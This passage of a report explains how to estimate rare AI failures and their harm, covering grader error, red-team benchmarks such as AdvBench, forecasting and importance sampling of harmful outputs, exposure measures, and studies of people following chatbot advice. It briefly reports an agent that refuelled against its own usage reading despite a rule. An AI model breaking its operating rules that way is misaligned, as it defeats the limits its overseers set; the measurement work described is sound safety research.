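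A grader's accuracy can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two graders on answers from two models to questions in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. On the biology questions, one grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. (A perfect grader scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.) Reusing one model's calibration for both produced a comparison that ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The correction for the grader's errors also divides by this value, so it becomes unstable as the value approaches zero. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, degraded more gradually.

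Fiedler recommends checking this value before trusting a corrected estimate. The check is sensible for ordinary accuracy scores but offers little protection when failures are rare. The grader in the worked example scores 0.899, yet a tiny error in its specificity can still double the corrected estimate or reduce it to zero.

Calibration sets are often far too small for rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a paper were similar, and estimated the model's specificity from 94 dissimilar pairs. The model got three wrong, which is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%. That range is workable for counting something common, but useless for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

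Epidemiologists met the same problem in antibody surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) reports simulations in which the correction overestimated prevalence when no more than 5% of people had been infected and specificity was 95% or lower. Most of this bias came from replacing negative estimates with zero, which removes low errors but not high ones. When prevalence was 1% and specificity was 99%, 95% intervals contained the true prevalence only 90% or 91% of the time.

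A grader can also miss every failure in a batch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader that caught roughly a fifth of the known types of failure in AI agents handling customer transactions. In one batch, it raised no flags even though failures were present. No correction can recover a failure rate from that result, because there are no flags to scale up.

### OpenAI's figures for users in crisis

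In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million weekly users, that would be 70,000 and 150,000 people, with some overlap.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives". It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The announcement does not include the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or indicate whether the percentages already allow for its mistakes. The table shows the corrected percentages, assuming that the published ones are raw flagged shares and that the detector's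 sensitivity is 90%.

| Assumed specificity, per user per week | Psychosis or mania (0.07% flagged) | Suicidal planning (0.15% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.078% | 0.167% |
| 99.99% | 0.067% | 0.156% |
| 99.95% | 0.022% | 0.111% |
| 99.9% | none (the formula gives a negative number) | 0.056% |

A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would be excellent by most standards, but its false alarms alone could account for the entire psychosis figure. Removing them would cut the suicide figure by about two-thirds. The true numbers could also be higher than OpenAI's if the detector misses many people and rarely raises a false alarm.

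The announcement also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating whether ChatGPT's *responses* were desirable, not whether users were ill, so this figure should not be used in the formula as the detector's accuracy. Their disagreement does limit how well anyone can calibrate a grader of responses. If every response has a right rating and two clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate, this level of agreement implies that each is right about 82% to 87% of the time. That may be good enough for a set of hard test cases, where bad responses are common. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, false alarms would far outnumber real failures.

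OpenAI's percentages help to estimate how many vulnerable people bring a crisis to ChatGPT. They are not error rates, because ChatGPT may have answered most of these people well. For real traffic, OpenAI gave only the reduction in undesirable responses, without the rate before or after. The percentages also don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many of these people may have been just as ill or suicidal before they opened it.

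### No failures in 3,000 tests

A perfect grader would still leave the problem of too few trials. If a model fails at rate r and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on r is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

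A system with no failures in 3,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

| Tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

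The top row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much finding no failures on that set should change someone's estimate of a model's failure rate. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the result favours the lower one by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures, and that for the rarest ones developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

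The rule of three applies to independent tests, and repeated runs of one task are seldom independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) analyses 456 runs of an AI agent on 114 tasks, in which the agent never broke one particular rule. Treating every run as independent gives an upper limit of 0.66% on the violation rate, but counting only the tasks gives 2.6%, which is easier to defend. The limit also covers only what the rule literally forbids. Another rule told the agent to check its usage before refuelling, and no run broke it, but in one run the agent checked and then refuelled against its own reading.

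Grader error raises the upper limit on the failure rate further. If the grader catches only 20% of failures, 3,000 tests with no flagged failures are equivalent to about 600 such tests with a perfect grader, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards information about how close the model came to failing. The same model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in every thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures among far more queries than they test. Their method has four steps:

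1. For each test query, estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can come from sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
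4. Extend the line to the share that matches the planned deployment. For 90,000 queries, that is one in 90,000. Convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

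Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a thousand. The exponent halves, from −6 to −3, as the number of queries grows tenfold. If the trend is a straight line on the score scale, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or 18%. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures.

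The main experiments covered 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology, using Claude models from 2024. When Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were off by a factor of ten at most, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these large errors probably concern tiny probabilities, where a large ratio makes little practical difference. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve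 to all the scores. This is an advantage because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

A developer who wants to know how many failures to expect needs the sum of the elicitation probabilities over all queries, not the highest one. Jones and colleagues also forecast two quantities closer to that sum. Their forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold were off by a factor of about six on average. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer were off by a factor of about 20. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words.

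The test and deployment queries also came from the same pool, which makes forecasting easier than it would be in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested.

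They identify two assumptions that can fail. The line may bend beyond the tested range, or the test set may lack a rare kind of query that causes most of the failures. If one query in 10,000 nearly always makes the model fail, a sample of 900 has a 91% chance of containing no such queries, while 90,000 queries will contain about nine. A line fitted to a sample without them cannot predict their effect. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that fitting a line to only ten points tends to push forecasts upward, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than not. The method cannot serve as a cautious upper limit, because the direction of its error depends on which queries are missing.

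Their own remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this typically reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about three.

### Tail risks within a single query

Estimating elicitation probabilities by brute force is expensive. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper from April 2026, reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

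estimated probability = average of (harmful or not) × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered copy)

Each answer is scored 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. If half of the altered copy's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. Pinterest's weighting of suspicious posts uses the same principle.

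The researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison is unreliable at probabilities that low, because the brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per request, and each would contain only about one harmful answer.

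They also show that sampling one answer per request misses many requests that can produce a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The number of requests with at least one flag in 10,000 answers is very sensitive to false positives. Even if all 10,000 answers to a request were harmless, a grader with a specificity of 99.99% would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one. For 82% of requests, the grader flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers, so its false-positive rate on that model's typical answers, presumably refusals, must be very low. The rate could still be higher on the borderline answers that other models give more often.

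The same 63% is the chance of at least one failure in a deployment where a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of none.

Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, and found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to others. Their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases were good at predicting the worst cases among the remaining 70%, but the split was random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the worst cases among requests about something new would be a harder test.

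The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside researchers do not have for most commercial systems. It has been tried only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. To convert its results into an error rate in use, researchers would need to know how often real users send each kind of query and how those users word it.

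## Exposure: who meets the errors, and how often

The number of people who get a wrong answer depends on exposure as well as on the model's error rate in use. Exposure is contact between a person and a model's outputs, and an analyst can count it in persons, conversations, messages or days of use.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a report on how people use ChatGPT for medical matters, measures healthcare use by messages, weekly users and daily users. More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare. One in four of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 200 million people, asks about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people do so each day. The weekly and daily figures are compatible if the average health user asks on about 1.4 days a week, because 40 million people a day adds up to 280 million person-days a week. OpenAI puts the number of health messages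 at "billions" a week. If that means 2 billion, each health user sends about ten a week on average.

At an invented rate of one seriously wrong reply per 1,000 of these messages, ChatGPT would give 2 million such replies a week. The risk would look very different depending on the unit used to measure it.

| Unit of exposure | Chance of at least one seriously wrong reply |
|---|---|
| One message | 0.1% |
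| One user for a week (10 messages) | 1.0% |
| One user for a year (520 messages) | 41% |

From the same data, a company could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of its replies are reliable, and a critic could say that two in five regular users get a seriously wrong reply every year.

### From risk per use to risk per person

The lower rows of the table use the same reasoning as the rule of three. If each use goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of m uses go right is (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

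risk per person = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

When m × p is small, the result is close to m × p, so ten messages at 0.1% give about 1%. For heavier use, m × p is too high. It gives 52% for 520 messages and an impossible 200% for 2,000, because m × p is the average *number* of wrong replies per person, and some people get several.

The formula assumes that everyone sends the same number of messages and that each message carries the same risk, whoever sends it. If either assumption is false, the errors cluster, and the formula overstates how many people they reach. Suppose a million users ask a chatbot 100 million health questions in a year, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Every row below has the same total of 100,000 wrong answers.

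| How the errors fall | People with at least one wrong answer | Wrong answers per affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks 100 questions at the same risk | 95,200 | 1.05 |
| A tenth of users ask 910 questions each and the rest ask 10 | 68,700 | 1.5 |
| Everyone asks 100 questions, but all the errors fall on 1% of users | 10,000 | 10 |

In the last row, the error rate is 10% for a group of 10,000 people and zero for everyone else. An analyst who had only the overall rate would report nearly ten times the true number of people affected, and would miss that a small group was getting very poor service.

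Some uses of AI are more common among people who may be more vulnerable. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. The share was 28% among people aged 18 to 29 and 8% among those over 50.

A developer that can link failures to accounts doesn't need the formula, because it can count the accounts with at least one failure. OpenAI already uses this method to count how many users are in crisis in a given week.

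### A thousand errors, for one person or a thousand people

A chatbot that gives 1,000 wrong answers in a year could give them all to one person or one each to 1,000 people. The error rate is the same in both cases. If people act on every answer and each wrong one has a 1% chance of injuring them, the harm chain also gives the same expected number of injuries, ten.

The harm chain's estimate of ten is right for the thousand people. The lone user has a 99.996% chance of being hurt at least once, but is only one person, so if the injury is death, the harm chain has overstated the toll by a factor of ten.

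Other harms build up with repetition. Most people would dismiss one false assurance that their neighbours are spying on them, but hundreds over several months might feed a delusion, much as in the long conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe. A thousand such errors could therefore make one user seriously ill, yet do little or no harm if spread across a thousand people.

A count of people exposed is roughly adequate for one-off dangers such as a wrong drug dose. For cumulative harms, an analyst needs to know how many people met one error, how many met ten, and how many met hundreds. A warning shown to every user could help people who each meet a single error, but protecting someone who meets hundreds probably requires noticing that the same account keeps triggering the same failure.

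### Personal and ambient exposure

So far exposure has meant typing a question into a chatbot. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, by Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, uses a broader definition from research on air pollution. Pollution researchers distinguish the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air from the amount a particular resident breathes in. By analogy, personal AI exposure is direct and voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient AI exposure comes from systems that affect people whether or not they choose to use AI, including algorithms that rank search results, sort patients in emergency departments and assess insurance claims.

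In the harm chain, N counts only users, so it leaves out anyone whose exposure is only ambient. In KFF's poll, 32% of adults had turned to AI for health advice in the past year, but 68% had used a search engine for it. So at least 36% of adults must have searched for health information without reporting that they used AI for it, and many of them will have seen an AI Overview or a similar summary. It isn't always clear whether exposure is ambient, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, someone may choose to open an app and then scroll through health videos that an algorithm selected.

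They propose describing each person's exposure along five dimensions:

- access, meaning whether the person has the devices, connection and skills to use AI at all;
- tool portfolio, or which systems the person uses and through which channels;
- intensity, which covers frequency, duration and whether use is growing;
- purpose, such as work, health, emotional support or entertainment;
- dependency, the degree to which the person relies on AI.

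These factors fit the harm chain reasonably well. Access helps determine N, and intensity and purpose together determine q, the number of relevant questions per user. The choice of tool affects the error rate, since products differ. Dependency probably has most influence on whether someone acts on a wrong answer. "Uses AI daily" is therefore a poor measure of exposure, because it groups a programmer who generates code all day with a lonely teenager who talks to a companion bot all night.

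Parikh and colleagues illustrate the framework with a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults from AmeriSpeak, a nationally representative panel. The survey found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Overall, 17% of adults used AI for health, with rates of 30% among Black adults, 16% among White adults and 9% among Hispanic adults. Parikh and colleagues therefore predict that any health effects of AI, good or bad, will reach Black adults first.

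They warn that the subgroups are small, and newer data give good reason to doubt the prediction. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026, in which 39% of Hispanic adults, 35% of Black adults, 29% of White adults and 56% of English-speaking Asian adults used chatbots for health. Small samples alone can't easily explain the jump from 9% to 39% among Hispanic adults. If the AmeriSpeak survey had about 200 Hispanic respondents, as its size suggests, the margin of error around 9% would be roughly four points, or somewhat more after weighting. The questions also differed, since the AmeriSpeak category included symptom checkers and fitness apps, and use was growing quickly. Whatever the cause, an exposure estimate for a subgroup can be badly out of date within a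 year.

### What usage logs leave out

Much of what researchers know about AI use comes from companies' own records. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects this way to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. A tobacconist's records would show how much each customer smokes, and perhaps that some heavy smokers stop coming. But they would leave out non-smokers, so researchers couldn't use them to calculate the relative risk of lung cancer, or even the share of the population that smokes.

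This is a strong objection to using logs to measure health effects, but a weaker one to using them for the earlier steps of the harm chain. Logs are usually better than surveys for measuring the number of questions per user and the share of wrong answers, because people misremember how much they use their devices. Both logs and surveys still need to be linked to medical outcomes. According to Parikh and colleagues, no nationally representative survey yet connects AI use to health.

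Most epidemiological comparisons rest on the stable unit treatment value assumption: one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome, and the exposure is the same for everyone who receives it. Parikh and colleagues argue that neither part holds for AI.

The first violation is interference, where one person's use affects other people. Feed algorithms learn from collective behaviour, so one person's use can change what a friend sees. A user can also pass on bad advice. Suppose a chatbot causes 4 extra injuries per 10,000 users and, through advice passed on, 1 per 10,000 non-users. A study comparing the two groups would find a difference of 3 per 10,000. With 10 million people in each group, that would imply 3,000 extra injuries, when the true number is 5,000. The estimate is 2,000 too low because it subtracts the 1,000 extra injuries among non-users from the chatbot's effect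 and also leaves them out of the total.

The second violation is multiple versions of treatment. A chatbot adapts its replies to each user, and the company may change the model from month to month, so two people who use the same product every day receive different treatments. This seems less damaging than interference. Diets and psychotherapy also vary from person to person, and an average effect across all versions is still the right number for counting injuries in the population studied. That average can't be relied on for a different population or for next year's model.

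### The missing denominator

Regulators and researchers who collect reports of AI incidents often have counts of injuries but no measure of exposure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, the count alone cannot show whether systems are failing more often, people are reporting more, detection has improved, or twice as many people are using AI.

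For some technologies, it isn't clear what to count as exposure. With deepfakes, the denominator could be all synthetic media files, all the people who see them, or all the situations in which one could do damage. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, but nobody knows how many decisions AI influences, because neither employers nor vendors have to disclose it.

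Santoro considers healthcare the hardest case and describes three possible denominators. One is the inference, which is any output a model produces, whether or not a clinician sees it. Another is the AI-assisted decision, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is the patient encounter in which any AI system is active. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 such encounters in a year, each with 200 model outputs and five AI-assisted decisions, and records 20 injuries.

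| Denominator | Exposures in a year | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 2,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI-assisted decision | 50,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Patient encounter | 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

The number of inferences is the easiest of the three denominators to inflate, even by accident. If a software update doubles the number of risk scores that run unseen in the background, the injury rate per inference halves, but no patient is safer. Counting encounters gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that decided the treatment. For most purposes the decision looks like the best choice, because a wrong output can rarely hurt a patient until someone responds to it. Most hospital record systems do not yet log such decisions, although Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Santoro also wants any denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Without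 that breakdown, an overall rate can hide clustering in which 1% of people receive all the errors.

### Miles driven and posts viewed

Santoro makes an exception for automated vehicles. Their crashes and miles driven are both observable, partly because US regulators require companies to report, so anyone can calculate crashes per million miles. Miles driven are still an imperfect measure of exposure, because a mile on an empty motorway is not the same exposure as a mile in city traffic at night.

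Social media companies estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules, and their denominator, views, is closer to what a chatbot would need. Facebook (2019) calls its measure prevalence. It counts views rather than posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times likelier to enter the sample than a post seen once. Facebook compares the method to estimating the concentration of a pollutant from air samples. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers, and calculates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam.

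When YouTube (2021) first published the share of views that went to videos violating its policies, it was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. NZ Herald reported that the rate had been 0.63% to 0.72% in late 2017, and that YouTube would not disclose the total number of such views. Without that total, readers can't tell whether harm fell along with the rate. If views of harmless videos doubled and views of harmful ones stayed the same, the rate would roughly halve.

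Prevalence also moves for reasons that have little to do with how well a platform is doing. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier, and attributes the rise to events in the world. Changes in the rules or the graders can have a similar effect:

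- Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025, because videos that had been acceptable now counted as violations.
- Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in measured prevalence largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work.
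- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help to measure prevalence in the company's next reports, which makes comparisons across the change less certain.

The equivalent for a chatbot is its error rate in actual use, and OpenAI's counts of failures per 100,000 replies come close to it. Dobi and colleagues show that a platform can produce such an estimate daily, as Pinterest does.

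Neither measure counts the people exposed, however. Someone who views 1,000 Facebook posts at a prevalence of 0.2% will see two violent posts on average. The formula for repeated uses gives an 86% chance of seeing at least one. But Facebook personalises its feed, so some viewers probably see dozens and many see none.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

OpenAI's own figures are the largest. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) says that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. That is more than the 200 million implied by the company's "one in four" figure from the same month, perhaps because "wellness" includes diet and exercise. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* still gave 230 million on 18 June 2026. Five weeks later, Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*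 reported a new company figure of more than 300 million. A 30% rise in five weeks is unlikely, so OpenAI was probably repeating its January number in June.

eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) turned the 300 million people into 300 million *questions* a week. At ten messages per person, the real number of messages would be about 3 billion. An analyst who took eWeek's figure as N × q would underestimate the expected injuries by a factor of ten.

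AI errors can also harm people other than the user. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate that in October 2026 Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else. A wrong answer to one of these messages could injure a child or an elderly parent who has never used a chatbot.

Survey estimates of how many people in the US use AI for health information vary. A second poll by KFF (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. PBS cites a Pew survey from October 2025 in which about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes. OpenAI's own survey produced by far the highest figure.

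| Survey | When | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmeriSpeak, in Parikh and colleagues | 2025 | Health-related AI, including fitness apps | 17% |
| Pew, cited by PBS | October 2025 | Health information from chatbots at least sometimes | about 20% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Health information at least monthly | 29% |
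| Pew, in Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever, for any of eight health reasons | 34% |
| OpenAI | published January 2026 | Health or healthcare in the past three months | 60% |

The three independent surveys from 2026 agree well, considering how different their questions were, but OpenAI's survey does not fit with them. The gap between Pew's 34% and OpenAI's 60% is about 70 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, even though OpenAI's question covered only three months and Pew's covered any use at all. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI's report does not explain how the company did its survey. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), which had early access to the report, describes a survey of ChatGPT *users*. If the 60% comes from that survey, it is a share of people who already use the product, which is the cigarette-buyer problem again.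 AmeriSpeak found that 57% of adults use generative AI for personal purposes, and 60% of 57% is 34%, the same as Pew's figure. The match is partly luck, since the surveys date from different years and not everyone who uses AI uses ChatGPT, but the explanation is plausible. About a third is a much safer estimate than three in five for the share of American adults who use chatbots for health.

Most of that use isn't dangerous. OpenAI's definition of healthcare includes up to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. In a Gallup survey for West Health, a group of US health non-profits, 59% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had asked about nutrition or exercise, and 46% had asked about the side effects of medicines. People who ask a chatbot whether they need medical care at all are more relevant to the harm chain. Kikuchi and colleagues estimate that this group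 is 15% of adults, and KFF estimates 16%, or about 40 million people. Neither survey reports how many times a year these people ask, so an analyst would have a fairly good value for N but would still have to guess q.

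## From a wrong output to an injury

The invented health chatbot in the first section had users who acted on 20% of its wrong answers and came to serious harm from 1% of those actions. Benchmarks supply neither number, because a benchmark test ends once the grader has marked the output. Both are conditional probabilities, chances that apply only once something else has happened:

a = P(action | wrong output)

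h = P(injury | wrong output and action)

The vertical bar means "given". Trust in the system raises a, and so does an error that looks plausible. The value of h depends mainly on how serious the person's condition is and how much time there is to correct the mistake before it does damage.

A second opinion can lower either a or h. A pharmacist who stops a customer from taking a wrong dose lowers a, while a doctor who spots the mistake the next morning lowers h. An analyst who counts the same safeguard in both will underestimate the number of injuries.

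### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone. They could then revise their answers after seeing one from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them. CORA raised their accuracy overall, but it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The table, calculated from the published totals, shows what happened in those 92.

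| Physician's first answer | Decisions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | 44 | 44 |
| **Total** | **92** | **61** |

Three different percentages could be used as the value of *a* here. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right switched to a wrong answer 35% of the time (17 of 48). Of all CORA's wrong answers, 18% turned a right decision into a wrong one (17 of 92), and 66% were followed by a wrong final decision (61 of 92). For a count of gross harm, *a* should be close to 66%, although some of those physicians may have kept a wrong answer of their own that differed from CORA's.

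A wrong answer seems much more likely to mislead physicians when it looks plausible. Physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, and physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously.

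A randomised trial had a similar result. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If scores on the three cases with sound advice were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was presumably larger.

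People with less training may follow wrong advice more often. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones in clear-cut situations. With a version called Health-Dept-Bot, they followed 90.5% of correct answers and only 9.1% of incorrect ones, apparently because its interface slowed them down. However, 9.1% is one in eleven, so the sample may have been tiny.

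Asking people how much they trust AI is a poor way to estimate *a*. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) reports an experiment on computer security in which participants completed 16 of 30 tasks using a chatbot's incorrect advice. Four participants rated their trust in the chatbot as very low but still finished the task. One participant opened two firewall ports on the chatbot's advice, then said that a chatbot could not be trusted to help an ordinary person secure a computer.

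These experiments put the figure anywhere from about 9% to 66%, which makes the invented 20% look rather low. But their participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. A person with real chest pain might check more carefully, or might be too frightened to check at all. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 487 adults in which those under more mental strain were less inclined to verify AI health advice and more inclined to follow it unverified.

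Surveys suggest that people often do not get a second opinion on AI health advice. In KFF's poll from early 2026, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health and 58% of those who had asked about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. West Health reports that 14% of recent users skipped a visit they would otherwise have made because of what AI told them. It projects this to 14 million Americans, which looks too high because, by its own count, 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Neither survey separates good advice from bad, and some of the skipped visits would surely have been unnecessary.

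### Right answers that never reach the user

The harm chain starts from a wrong output, but people can also make mistakes after a correct one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, which was led from Oxford. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website.

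The models did well when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario, but much worse when a member of the public was involved.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

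The first drop occurred partly because participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

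The second drop happened between what the models suggested and what participants wrote down. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose about as well as the users and was better at naming conditions, a comparison that matters for net harm.

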